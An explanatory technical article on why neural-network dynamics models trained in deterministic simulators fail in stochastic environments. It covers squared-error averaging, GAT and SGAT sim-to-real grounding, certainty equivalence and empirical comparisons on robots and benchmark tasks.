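# Why neural-network models trained in deterministic simulators fail in stochastic environments, and what can be done about it

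## Simulators, learned models and the kinds of noise

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from experience which actions bring it reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a dynamics model, which predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. Today this model is usually a neural network. A controller can test a sequence of actions on the model before trying it on the real system, which saves time and reduces damage to hardware.

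Neural-network controllers are often trained in simulators, many of which are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Real systems are seldom deterministic. For example, a wheel may slip on one run and grip on the next. As a result, a controller that performs well in its simulator often performs badly in a stochastic environment. This failure has several causes, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

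### The control problem

The standard description of a control task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s' | s, a), a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. In a deterministic environment a single next state has probability 1, while in a stochastic environment the probability is spread over several next states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

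*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses a stock-control example with three states. A shop has room for two units of an item, and the state is the number in stock in the morning. The shopkeeper orders more, the delivery arrives at once, and customers then ask for no units with probability 0.1, one unit with probability 0.7 or two units with probability 0.2. Unsold units stay for the next day. Each unit ordered costs 1, and each day carries a further cost equal to the square of the gap between units available and units demanded, which penalises both unmet demand and leftover stock. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed.

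A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the total reward the agent collects from some point onward, and the value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, meaning the average over all chance outcomes. For a three-day period, Gammelli and colleagues work backwards from the last day to find the best policy, which is to order one unit when the shelf is empty and nothing otherwise. A shop can then expect a total cost of 3.7 if it starts empty and 2.7 if it starts with one unit.

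Many tasks have no fixed last day. In that case the return gives less weight to later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

If every reward equals 1, this sum comes to 1/(1−γ), which *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) calls the "effective planning horizon". With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. The limit is gradual, and a reward 100 steps away still has a weight of about 0.37. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, also interprets 1−γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. For a robot that acts every 0.1 seconds, γ = 0.95 gives an effective horizon of about two seconds. The effective horizon matters for learned models because small errors in each predicted step can grow over roughly that many steps.

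### How a model-based controller works

The shopkeeper knows the transition function and has three states to consider, so ordinary arithmetic is enough. A walking robot has a continuous state with dozens of dimensions (joint angles, speeds, the position of the body), and nobody can write down exactly what happens when a foot hits the ground, so the controller has to learn the dynamics from data.

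Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, built a controller of this kind whose parts are easy to see:

1. The simulated robot starts from varied positions and takes random actions. The program stores each transition (s, a, s').
2. A network f learns to predict the change s' − s. Two successive states are often so alike that a network asked for s' itself has trouble picking up the effect of the action. Training makes the average of ‖(s' − s) − f(s, a)‖², the squared error, as small as possible.
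3. At every time step a planner draws many random action sequences of the same length. It runs each one through the network, feeding every predicted state back in as the next input, and adds up the rewards along the way.
4. The controller executes only the first action of the best sequence, observes where the system has actually gone, and plans again.
5. From time to time the program adds the new transitions to its data and retrains the network, because the planner visits states that random actions rarely reach.

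Steps 3 and 4 together are model-predictive control (MPC). The method emerged in the 1970s in chemical engineering, where, as Gammelli and colleagues explain, processes moved slowly enough for the computers of the time to solve an optimization problem between one decision and the next. Planning again at every step gives the controller feedback, so it can still perform well with an imperfect model. However, the feedback arrives only after each action, which the controller has to choose based on a prediction. If that action drives the robot off a ledge, planning again afterwards is of little use.

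The 2017 controller learned usable gaits from less than four hours of random-action data for each simulated robot, although its final performance stayed below that of methods that learn a policy directly without a model. Later work has changed many parts of the method, but *TD-MPC2* (2023), for example, still scores candidate action sequences by simulating them with a learned model. The basic method also still appears in teaching and in surveys, where the term "world model" now often covers dynamics models. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) describes minimizing the squared error of one-step predictions as the most straightforward way to learn such a model, and the 2026 textbook by Gammelli and colleagues presents the same cycle of collecting data, fitting a model and planning with it. Gammelli and colleagues also warn that optimizers tend to exploit a model's mistakes, a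 problem called model exploitation.

### Three meanings of "deterministic"

The phrase "trained in a deterministic simulator" can mean that the simulator, the network or the data is deterministic. These usually occur together, but each causes a different failure.

Suppose a simulator of the shop has customers buy exactly one unit every day, the most likely amount. Starting from an empty shelf, a shopkeeper pays 3 over three days whether they order one unit a day or never order anything, so the two policies do equally well in the simulator. Under the real, random demand, ordering one unit whenever the shelf is empty costs 3.7 on average, and never ordering costs 4.5. The simulator leaves out the days on which the two policies differ. A policy that learns by trial and error directly in the simulator, without a dynamics model, is just as exposed to this failure.

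The network can be deterministic even when the environment is stochastic. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) defines the environment's transition function as stochastic, then learns a function that maps each state and action to one next state. If the shop opens with two units on the shelf, it may close with two, one or none, but such a network predicts a single number, and minimizing squared error moves that number towards the average, 0.9 units. The usual advice is to choose a training method that suits the system. *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) associates squared error with deterministic transitions, and maximum likelihood (choosing the probability distribution under which the observed data are most probable) with stochastic ones. However, software will fit a model to noisy data using squared error without a warning.

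A separate problem is that the training data may cover too few states and actions. If a shop orders one unit and sells one unit every day, its shelf is empty every morning, and a year of records contains a single state and a single action. The first day without a customer leaves a unit over, and a model trained on those records has no example of what happens next. This is distribution shift, a difference between the states and actions in the training data and those that occur in use. It can also arise with a real, noisy system, for instance if engineers record flights only in calm weather or discard failed runs. Conversely, a noise-free simulator can supply fairly broad data if the starting states and actions vary enough. Nagabandi and colleagues varied both. They also added a little random noise to the training inputs and outputs to make the model more robust, but this noise did not represent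 randomness in the robot itself.

These distinctions affect what a repair can achieve. A network that can output a whole distribution will still learn a spread close to zero if all its data come from a noise-free simulator. Noisy data do not help a one-output network represent the noise, because training averages it away. All three conditions can affect a dynamics model at once. A policy that learns directly in the simulator predicts no next state, so only the simulator and the range of situations it covers matter. If the policy instead trains on transitions from a learned model, which is also common, the limits of that model affect it too.

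### Kinds of noise and uncertainty

Process noise is randomness in how the state evolves, while observation noise is error in measuring the state. A gust of wind that pushes a cyclist sideways is process noise because it changes the cyclist's actual position, and all later motion starts from there. A bathroom scale that shows two different weights within a minute has observation noise, since the person's weight hasn't changed. *Reinforcement Learning* writes the two as separate random inputs, one to the function that produces the next state and one to the function that produces the reading. Observation noise can still disturb the system indirectly, because a controller that relies on a false reading will choose the wrong action.

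Missing information can look like noise as well. The order of a shuffled deck of cards is already fixed, yet the next card surprises anyone who sees only the backs. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a benchmark that adds controlled randomness to Atari video games, express this with a standard identity. Let o be what the agent observes and s the true state behind it. Then

Var[s' | o, a] = E[Var[s' | s, a]] + Var[E[s' | s, a]],

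where the outer average and the outer variance run over all the true states that fit the observation. The first term is the real randomness of the environment. The second exists only because the agent cannot tell some states apart. In a fully deterministic game the first term is zero and the second may be large, so even a simulator without any randomness can look stochastic to an agent with a partial view.

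Barsainyan and colleagues distinguish five types of difficulty. Two are process noise in the sense used here: the game may carry out an action other than the one the agent chose, or a random event may occur whatever the agent does. In one version of Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of blocks, a struck block survives with probability 0.15. A third type is drift, where the rules change over time and old data become misleading. The other two concern perception. In one, the agent must learn to interpret screen images, and in the other, some state variables are missing.

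Uncertainty of any of these kinds can be aleatoric, epistemic or both. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that remains however much data one collects, while epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data would reduce. The next roll of a die known to be fair has only aleatoric uncertainty. The next throw of a bent coin also has epistemic uncertainty, because nobody knows how often the coin lands heads. After 100 throws the estimated share of heads has a standard error of about 0.05, and after 10,000 throws about 0.005, but the outcome of the next throw is still uncertain.

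A controller should respond differently to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the task, so the controller has to choose actions that work well on average or that avoid the worst outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty is a reason to gather more data or avoid unfamiliar states. A model that outputs one overall spread may mix the two. As *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes, a stochastic model's randomness can represent noise in the real transition or a shortage of data. Separating them requires an additional method, such as an ensemble of networks.

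### Why common benchmarks reveal little about noise

Nagabandi and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated swimmer, half-cheetah, hopper and ant in MuJoCo, a physics engine that is a standard test bed for research on continuous control. Transitions in its locomotion tasks are deterministic for all practical purposes. *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2023) confirmed this by sampling states from an agent's trajectories, applying random actions, and estimating how much the next state varies for a given state and action, relative to the ordinary spread of states.

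On these deterministic tasks, a model that outputs a single prediction has the right form, because each state and action lead to only one next state. A good score is evidence that the network has captured complicated physics, including the abrupt forces when a foot touches the ground, but it is very weak evidence about how the same controller would behave in wind or on a slippery floor. Random starting positions do not change this, because they only vary where a run begins and every transition after that is still deterministic.

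Atari games have been the other common test bed, and Barsainyan and colleagues describe them as deterministic or nearly so. Researchers have long added some randomness, such as "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. But a controller that copes with sticky actions may still fail under another kind of noise. The STORI team tested DreamerV3 and STORM, two agents that learn a world model and use it to train a policy. When the team added random events to Breakout, scores fell to 15% of the baseline. The gap between the true variance of outcomes and the variance in the learned model rose from 1.25 to about 300 for DreamerV3, and from 1.32 to about 325 for STORM.

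The size of the fall in score is uncertain because each result comes from three training runs, and DreamerV3's baseline score of 60.7 had a spread of ±41.9. Barsainyan and colleagues say the result confirms that irreducible randomness is a challenge for deterministic world models, but this does not quite fit the agents they tested, since STORM's model has a random component. The variance figures suggest a different problem, which is that a model able to represent a spread of outcomes can still learn one that is far too narrow.

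## What a deterministic model leaves out

When several next states are possible, the training method determines which single value a deterministic model returns. Training with squared error gives the average of the outcomes, as in the shop example, and some other methods give the most likely one. In both cases, the planner receives only that value, not the range of possible outcomes.

### Squared error and the average outcome

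Take one state and one action, and let Y be the next state. Y varies from trial to trial, with mean μ and variance σ². If the model predicts a fixed number c, its expected squared error is

E[(Y − c)²] = σ² + (μ − c)².

This follows from writing Y − c as (Y − μ) + (μ − c) and squaring it. The cross term, 2(Y − μ)(μ − c), averages to zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. The choice of c does not affect σ², so the model does best by predicting μ, which makes (μ − c)² zero. A network does this for every state and action at once, as far as its size and data allow, so its output approximates the conditional mean, E[s' | s, a].

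The argument holds for a distribution of any shape, including one with a gap in the middle. For example, an action might lead to a next state near −1 or near +1 with equal probability, with the outcomes around each value following a Gaussian (a bell curve) with standard deviation 0.2. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1 + 0.2² = 1.04, so the best point prediction is 0, with an expected loss of 1.04. Predicting +1, which is about right half the time, has an expected loss of 2.04. Yet the next state has only about a 0.0003% chance of falling within 0.1 of 0, compared with about a 19% chance of falling within 0.1 of +1.

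More data only make the network's estimate of 0 more precise, and a larger network cannot reduce the loss below 1.04. The problem also cannot be detected from the loss, because one broad bell curve centred on 0 could produce the same value, and 0 would then be a sensible prediction. Switching to absolute error does not help, because it leads the network to predict the median, which in the fork is also 0.

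Suppose a controller is meant to bring the system to 0, with a penalty equal to the squared distance from it. The model predicts a penalty of 0 for the fork and 0.25 for another action that always leads to 0.5. The planner therefore chooses the fork, whose real expected penalty is 1.04. The error arises because the planner calculates the penalty of the average outcome instead of the average penalty over the outcomes. These are generally equal only if the penalty is a linear function of the next state. When planning further ahead, the planner also feeds the predicted 0 back into the model, although the training data contain practically no examples of what happens from that state.

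*Learning Multimodal Transition Dynamics for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) tests this on an artificial function. For inputs x between −0.3 and 0.3, the outcome is near 4x with probability 0.2 and near −4x with probability 0.8. At x = 0.25, the outcomes lie near +1 and −1, and their average is −0.6. A network trained with squared error predicted the average, which falls in the empty space between the two branches. The same network predicted well for x below −0.3, where all outcomes lie near 2.5, so a model can be accurate in one part of the state space and misleading in another.

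Moerland and colleagues also describe a case from video prediction. An earlier network by Oh and colleagues predicted the next screen image in Atari games and worked well for deterministic ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, ghosts choose a direction at random at each junction of a maze. If a ghost has two equally likely exits, the average of the possible images shows a half-strength ghost in each corridor. Another such junction produces quarter-strength copies, and within a few frames the ghosts blur away. A planner relying on these images would treat the maze as empty. The observation comes from a video of the network's predictions, and Moerland and colleagues left planning to later work, so the example does not measure how much the blurring would lower a player's score.

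Averages can also mislead when the noise has a single peak. *Neural ODE and SDE Models for Adaptation and Planning* (Han, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on cartpole, a task in which a cart moves to balance a pole, with a random Gaussian force pushing the cart at every step. One model learned only the average motion, and the other also learned a random component. Paths from the average-only model stayed too close to the average cart velocity, while those from the second model mostly covered the real range. A policy trained inside the average-only model did poorly in the noisy task, but one trained inside the second model came close to a policy trained directly in the task. The velocities predicted by the average-only model were possible, but they left out the larger disturbances that the policy needed to practise on.

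### The most likely outcome

A model can avoid impossible averages by returning the most likely next state, for instance by choosing from a list of possible states. If the fork led to +1 with probability 0.51, this model would always predict +1 and leave out the other 49% of outcomes.

Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, use an example with three actions to show how this leads to a bad decision. In the real environment, one action always gives a reward of +1. A risky action gives +10 with probability 0.2 and −1 with probability 0.8, so its expected reward is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, the highest of the three. The model returns only the most likely result of the risky action, which is −1, so the agent takes the certain +1 instead.

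The difference is only 0.2 in this example, but the same mistake occurs over a wide range of probabilities. If p is the chance of winning +10, the risky action is worth 11p − 1, which exceeds 1 whenever p is above about 0.18. The model does not predict the win until p passes 0.5, so it leads to the wrong action for any p between these two values. Rare losses cause the opposite mistake. An action that pays +1 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2 is worth −1.2, but the model predicts +1.

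### Grounded Action Transformation

The three-action example is a criticism of an earlier method, Grounded Action Transformation (GAT), which Hanna and Stone (2017), in *Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, introduced to correct a robot simulator using a small amount of real data. Adjusting a simulator in this way is called grounding. GAT leaves the simulator's internal code and parameters alone and changes the actions that go into it. Hanna, Desai and colleagues (2021), in *Grounded action transformation for sim-to-real reinforcement learning*, give the full procedure:

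1. Run the current policy on the real robot and in the simulator, and record the transitions from both.
2. Train a forward model f on the real transitions. Given a state and an action, it predicts the next state of the real robot.
3. Train an inverse model on the simulated transitions. Given a state and a desired next state, it predicts the action that produces this change in the simulator.
4. Whenever the policy chooses an action a in the simulator, replace it with g(s, a) = f_sim⁻¹(s, f(s, a)), where f_sim⁻¹ is the inverse model. The simulator then moves roughly as the real robot would have moved after a.
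5. Improve the policy in this grounded simulator, test it on the robot, and repeat the procedure with new data for as long as the results improve.

In one test of this replacement, Hanna and colleagues used two simulators of the NAO, a small humanoid robot, and treated the more realistic one, Gazebo, as the real world. When they commanded a shoulder joint to move to −15 degrees, it responded at once in the simpler simulator, SimSpark, but much more slowly in Gazebo. After grounding, g replaced the command with a weaker one, and the SimSpark joint slowed down too. Policies trained this way brought the arms closer to a target position than policies trained in the unmodified simulator.

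GAT worked well where the main problem was a systematic error in the simulator. On a real NAO, two rounds of GAT raised the speed of an already strong walking controller from 19.52 to 27.97 cm/s, a gain of 43%. Each round used 30,000 simulated walks, and the first used only 65 walks on the robot. GAT was also tested with a much simpler walking policy that at first did not move the robot at all. Over five trials each, the NAO advanced 4.95 cm on average after training with GAT and 1.3 cm without it.

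Hanna and colleagues also compared GAT with a simpler approach, adding random noise to the policy's actions during training. They ran ten trials of each method, again using Gazebo in place of the real world. GAT improved walking speed by 22.5% on average and failed to find a stable improvement in one trial. Action noise improved speed by 18.9% and failed in five trials, while training in the unmodified simulator improved it by 11.1% and failed in seven.

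None of these tests was designed to make the target environment especially random. In a random environment, the weak point is the forward model in step 2, which returns a single next state. Both papers describe this as the most likely state, but for tasks with continuous states, Hanna and colleagues say they trained the model with squared error, which makes it predict the mean. With Gaussian noise, the mean is also the most likely value, but in the fork, predicting the mean would lead GAT to reproduce a transition to 0.

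### Sampling from a distribution

Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation (SGAT) replaces the point prediction in step 2 with a probability distribution. In the version for continuous states, the forward model outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian for each element of the state. Each time the policy chooses an action, SGAT samples a next state from these Gaussians and passes it to the inverse model. The same state and action can then lead to different transformed actions, and so to different next states, even though the simulator is still deterministic. In the three-action example, the risky action wins about once in five attempts, and the agent can learn that it is worth 1.2.

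Squared error cannot train σ, since it only compares a prediction with an outcome. SGAT uses maximum likelihood instead, which means minimizing the negative log-likelihood. For one element of the state it is

L = log σ + (s' − μ)² / (2σ²) + constant.

If σ is fixed, minimizing L is the same as minimizing squared error. If σ can vary, a small σ makes the second term very large whenever the prediction is off, while a large σ raises the first term. L is lowest when μ is the mean of the outcomes and σ² is their variance.

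In the fork, this gives μ = 0 and σ ≈ 1.02. The controller from the earlier example would now calculate the correct expected cost of 1.04 and choose the other action. But the fitted Gaussian still has the wrong shape. It puts 38% of next states between −0.5 and 0.5, where the true share is 0.6%. If there were an obstacle at 0 with clear space on either side, the model would greatly overestimate the risk of hitting it. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote and suggest using a mixture density network, which outputs several weighted Gaussians, in such cases. Their version also draws noise separately for each element of the state, so it would not capture a bump that disturbs several joints together.

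Both methods are also limited because they can change the simulator only through its actions. They can reproduce a real transition only if some action has the same effect in the simulator. If a gust pushes a robot sideways and no motor command can do the same, SGAT may learn the gust correctly and still be unable to simulate it. A simulator with its own randomness is also a problem. Desai and colleagues explain that the inverse model would then have to take in a distribution over states and output a distribution over actions.

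### Tests with noise

Desai and colleagues first compared the two methods on Cliff Walking, a grid in which the agent must get around a cliff to reach a goal. The reward is +100 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling off the cliff, and −0.1 for each step. The simulator was deterministic, but in the environment that stood in for reality, the agent moved in a random direction with some probability at each step. For both methods, the team repeated grounding and policy improvement until the results stopped changing, then averaged each final policy's return over 10,000 episodes.

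SGAT had a higher average return than GAT at every noise level between 0 and 1. The methods tied at 0, where no move is random, and at 1, where every move is. GAT's policy always took the shortest path, along the edge of the cliff. If random moves are spread evenly over the four directions, the intended move is still the most likely one at any noise level below 1, so a forward model that returns the most likely state reproduces the original, noise-free simulator, and grounding changes nothing. The SGAT agent learned as if it were training in the noisy environment. The rewards strongly favour caution in this task. Two extra steps lower the return by 0.2, and falling instead of succeeding lowers it by 110, so a two-step detour improves the expected return if it reduces the chance of falling by as little as 0.2 percentage points.

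The next tests used two MuJoCo tasks, InvertedPendulum and HalfCheetah. The team again used a modified simulator as the real environment and added Gaussian noise of various strengths to the actions. The noise was the only difference in one version, while the other also made the pendulum ten times heavier or gave the cheetah 43% more mass. The team trained each method ten times.

On InvertedPendulum with noise alone, both methods did well. With the heavier pendulum, SGAT did better than the other method as the noise grew stronger, and HalfCheetah showed the same pattern with and without the extra mass. Training with random action noise worked well only at certain noise levels, depending on how much noise the team had chosen for training, whereas SGAT learned the amount from data. However, the tests suited SGAT because the noise was Gaussian, like the model's output, and entered through the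 actions, which are the only thing SGAT can change.

That guarantee does not hold on a real robot. The team put foam packing material under the turf of a robot soccer field, so the forces on a NAO's feet varied slightly from step to step. The starting controller walked at 14.66 cm/s on this surface and fell in every run. An optimizer then adjusted 16 of the controller's parameters in the grounded simulator, with a reward for speed and a penalty of 15 for falling. After each grounding step, the team tested the best policy from each method in ten runs.

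| | Speed after step 1 (cm/s) | Falls | Speed after step 2 (cm/s) | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 15.7 ± 2.98 | 6 of 10 | 18.5 ± 3.63 | 10 of 10 |
| SGAT | 16.9 ± 0.68 | 0 of 10 | 18.0 ± 2.15 | 1 of 10 |

After the second step, the two policies walked at almost the same speed, but the GAT policy fell every time and the SGAT policy fell only once. GAT's policy leaned forward to walk faster, while SGAT's took shorter steps and stayed upright. This fits the explanation that GAT averages out the uneven forces, so its simulator contains too few stumbles for the penalty to discourage leaning. On flat ground, the two methods produced very similar policies.

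If both policies had been equally likely to fall, a split as uneven as 10 to 1 would occur about once in 8,000 such comparisons. But the ten runs test only one policy from each method, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the team repeated the whole learning process. The experiment also covers only one type of robot on one surface. The evidence from the real robot is therefore much more limited than the evidence from the simulated tasks. Desai and colleagues recommend SGAT as the default because the two methods perform similarly in deterministic environments and nobody knows in advance how random a new environment will be.

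### Noisy targets in recent work

Correcting a simulator by modifying its input actions is still common. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) lists GAT, SGAT and two later variants, one that trains the action transformation by reinforcement learning and one that trains it adversarially against a second network. *ASAP* (2025) applies a similar idea to humanoid robots. It replays actions recorded on the real robot and learns a correction Δa, so that the simulator's next state becomes f_sim(s, a + Δa). With a deterministic simulator and one correction for each state and action, this still produces a single next state, so the method, like GAT, cannot represent a distribution over possible next states.

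*TAM* (2026), a paper on a correction module for robot arms, notes that these methods may need new real-world data when the policy changes. GAT's designers had noticed this problem too. Their corrections are accurate only near the states the old policy visited, and become less accurate as the policy improves.

A real robot can follow different paths even when it repeats the same actions, so comparing a real and a simulated run moment by moment is ambiguous. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) instead pools the joint positions, joint velocities and actions from whole runs and compares the real and simulated distributions using the Wasserstein distance. For a single variable, this amounts to sorting both sets of values and averaging the gaps between them. An optimizer then adjusts the simulator to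 reduce the distance. With less than five minutes of data from the real robot, the method substantially reduced the robot's drift.

However, a simulator can match distributions and still be deterministic. Dao and Fern fit corrections that are either fixed parameters or networks that return one value for each recent history of joint movements. A deterministic simulator that alternated between −1 and +1 would produce the same pool of positions as the fork, even though every step would be predictable. Comparing velocities and actions as well makes such a false match less likely but does not rule it out.

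*World Translation* (Yao, Chang and Chen, 2026) treats apparent randomness as missing information. A robot that senses only its own joints cannot detect a raised block before its foot touches it, but the simulator's state includes the block's position. The method extracts a compact code from the simulated transition, translates it into the corresponding code for the real robot, and uses that to predict the real next state. The random variation then comes from the simulated terrain.

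Yao and colleagues measured one-step prediction errors between pairs of simulators with different physics. For a humanoid on uneven blocks, their method's error was 0.035, compared with 0.119 for a network that predicted directly from the current readings and action. For a robot arm pushed by outside forces of up to 200 newtons, the errors were 0.401 and 0.741. The comparison favours their method because only their method can use the simulator's own transition, which already reflects the block or the push. Their method also cannot recover anything absent from the simulator, such as a load that only the real robot carries.

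In some noisy target environments, correcting the average motion is enough. Han and colleagues adapted a cartpole policy to longer poles with a method that reverses GAT. The trained policy and a model of the original task determine the desired next state, and an inverse model finds the action that produces it in the new task. Retraining only the last layer of the original model took 2,000 transitions from the new task, while training a new model to similar accuracy took 500,000. With random noise on the cart's velocity, policies adapted using the average motion still outperformed the unadapted policy over a range of pole lengths. The noise was the same in both tasks, and the original policy had already trained with it, so only the average motion needed correcting.

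## When a deterministic model is good enough

The adapted cartpole policies worked despite the noise, even though the correction adjusted only the average motion. Control theory explains why this can happen. In one class of problems, a controller that ignores the noise takes the same actions as one designed using the noise's full distribution, and in many others it performs almost as well.

### Certainty equivalence

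Take a system whose state s is a single number, such as a cart's distance from its target, and let

s' = αs + βa + w,

where a is the action, α and β are constants, and w is a random disturbance with mean 0 and variance σ², drawn independently at every step. Each step costs qs² + ra², which penalises both distance and effort. Suppose the expected cost from the next state onward is V(s') = p·s'². The expected future cost of an action is then

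E[p(αs + βa + w)²] = p(αs + βa)² + pσ².

The cross term again averages to zero. The noise therefore adds pσ² to the cost of every action, which leaves the best action unchanged. Minimizing ra² + p(αs + βa)² gives

a = −pαβs / (r + pβ²),

and σ does not appear. Substituting this action back in gives a cost that is again a multiple of s² plus a constant, so the argument also holds for the step before, and for every earlier one. If α, β, q and r all equal 1 and the task is long, p settles at about 1.62 and the best action is −0.62s. With σ = 0.5, the noise costs about 0.40 per step, which no controller can avoid.

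This result is called certainty equivalence. As Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty*, it holds for linear systems with quadratic cost and independent noise. Only the mean and variance of the noise enter the calculation, so a deterministic model can still lead to the best action when the noise has two separate peaks, even if the next state it predicts almost never occurs.

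The controller that wrongly chose the fork also had a quadratic penalty, but only the fork was noisy. The deterministic model therefore underestimated the fork's penalty by 1.04 but predicted the alternative's correctly. If the same disturbance had followed both actions, the real penalties would have been 1.04 for the fork and 1.29 for the alternative, and the controller would have been right to choose the fork.

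Certainty equivalence also requires the controller to observe the state before each action. If the controller in the numerical example calculated all its actions at the start, without observing the state again, the disturbances would add up, and the variance of the state would reach 20σ² after 20 steps. A controller that replans at every step, as in MPC, removes 62% of any deviation with its next action, which keeps the variance below about 1.17σ².

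### When the omitted cost matters

Most systems are not linear, but a similar calculation works approximately when the noise is small and V is smooth. If f is the predicted mean of the next state and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, then

E[V(f + w)] ≈ V(f) + ½·tr(∇²V·Σ).

Here ∇²V is the matrix of second derivatives of V, which measures how sharply V curves. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal elements. The formula is a Taylor expansion whose first-order term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. With one state variable, the added term is ½V''σ², and for V = p·s² it equals pσ², as before.

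A deterministic model leaves out this term, which can change the decision only if the term differs between actions, either because some actions are noisier or because some lead to states where V curves more sharply. For example, suppose a robot can take a wide passage with a predicted cost of 3.0 or a narrow one with a predicted cost of 2.8. Sideways deviations matter more in the narrow passage, so let V'' be 20 there and 1 in the wide one. With σ = 0.1, the expected costs are about 3.01 for the wide passage and 2.90 for the narrow one, so the narrow passage is still better. With σ = 0.2, they are 3.02 and 3.20, so the wide passage is better, but a planner with a deterministic model would still choose the narrow one.

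When the robot can adjust its action continuously, the loss is often much smaller than the omitted term. The term is proportional to σ², so it shifts the best action by order σ². Cost is nearly flat around its minimum, where a small shift δ raises it by only about δ², so the loss is of order σ⁴. Halving a small σ cuts the loss by a factor of about 16. Messerer and colleagues prove the σ⁴ result for a controller that observes the state and solves the noise-free problem again at every step. The proof assumes smooth dynamics and costs, no constraints, and a single, clearly defined best action in each state. It also assumes the controller has the correct noise-free dynamics, so it does not cover the errors of a learned model.

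Mohamed, Chakravorty and colleagues (2020) derive a loss of the same order in *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control*, for systems with small time steps and a cost quadratic in the action. They also argue that repeated deterministic planning is the best available method in practice. In a one-dimensional test with strong noise, this method had a lower and more consistent cost than a numerical solution of the full stochastic problem. But an exact solution of the stochastic problem cannot have a higher average cost, so the test shows how hard that problem is to solve accurately, not that the noise is irrelevant.

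The expansion fails at a cliff edge. Suppose V is flat up to the edge and falling costs 110, as in Cliff Walking. If the predicted position is two standard deviations from the edge, Gaussian noise carries the agent over it in 2.3% of cases, at an expected cost of 2.5. The formula gives an extra cost of zero because V has no curvature at the predicted position, and the higher-order terms are also zero there. If the lowest-cost noise-free plan runs exactly along the edge, half of all sideways disturbances, however small, cause a fall. A limit on the state, such as a maximum temperature in a chemical reactor, creates the same kind of edge. Messerer and colleagues use a numerical example to show that their result can fail under such constraints.

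### When a small squared error is enough

A learned model also makes errors in the average motion. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a condition under which small prediction errors lead to small errors in value. Let f be the learned model, f* the true dynamics, for now without noise, and V the value function of a policy in the learned model. The condition is that V is Lipschitz smooth, which means that for some constant L,

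|V(s) − V(s̃)| ≤ L‖s − s̃‖

for any two states s and s̃. Moving a state by a small distance then changes its value by at most L times that distance. With the reward function known, the error in the policy's expected return is at most

γ/(1−γ) · L · E‖f(s, a) − f*(s, a)‖.

A mean squared error of 0.0001 means that the average distance between prediction and outcome is at most 0.01. With L = 2 and γ = 0.99, the error in the return is then at most 1.98. The average is over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the real system, so a small error on the training data does not guarantee this bound if the policy leads to different states and actions.

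Without such a condition, a small squared error guarantees very little. Two positions on either side of a cliff edge can be a millimetre apart and differ in value by 110, so L would have to be very large. In linear control with quadratic costs, however, the values are also quadratic, so they are smooth over any limited range of states. Jiang presents this as a setting where learning with squared error works in theory and practice.

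Jiang notes that the argument extends to stochastic environments if the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions replaces the distance between two states. For a single predicted value, this is the average distance from the prediction to the possible outcomes. It is about 0.8σ for Gaussian noise around a correct mean, and about 1 for the fork when the model predicts 0. More training cannot remove this distance. But the result is only an upper limit, and the planner still chooses the best action in the linear-quadratic problem.

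### A test with and without a jump

Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas (2021), in *Model-based micro-data reinforcement learning*, tested how much predicting a distribution improves control. Their task was Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum with noise-free physics and a motor only at the joint between the links. At each step the controller applies a torque of −1, 0 or 1, and the reward is the height of the free end, from 0 when the pendulum hangs down to 4 when it stands upright.

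The controller was the same for every model. It planned with random action sequences, like the 2017 controller of Nagabandi and colleagues, and tried 100 sequences of ten actions at each step. For models with random outputs, it averaged the reward over five simulated runs of each sequence. Learning began with 200 steps of random actions, and the controller collected another 200 steps between training rounds.

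In one version of the task, the models predicted each link's angle as a number between −π and π. The angle jumps between these two values as a link passes through the upright position, the controller's target. If it is uncertain which side the link will be on, the prediction should have one peak near −π and another near π. The average of the two peaks can be 0, the angle of a link hanging straight down. In the other version, the models predicted the sine and cosine of each angle. These hardly change as a link passes through the upright position, so the jump disappears although the physics is the same.

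The table gives the average reward in the second half of training, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the same controller planning with the true dynamics scores 100. "Mean only" means the planner used the average of a trained model's predicted distribution instead of sampling from it.

| Model | Angles | Sine and cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with fixed noise | 21.5 | −1.1 |
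| Squared-error network with fixed noise | 61.2 | 94.7 |
| Squared-error network, mean only | 70.3 | 96.3 |
| One Gaussian with variable spread | 73.0 | 98.2 |
| One Gaussian, mean only | not reported | 98.7 |
| Mixture of ten Gaussians | 96.3 | 97.7 |
| Mixture of ten Gaussians, mean only | 70.9 | 98.6 |
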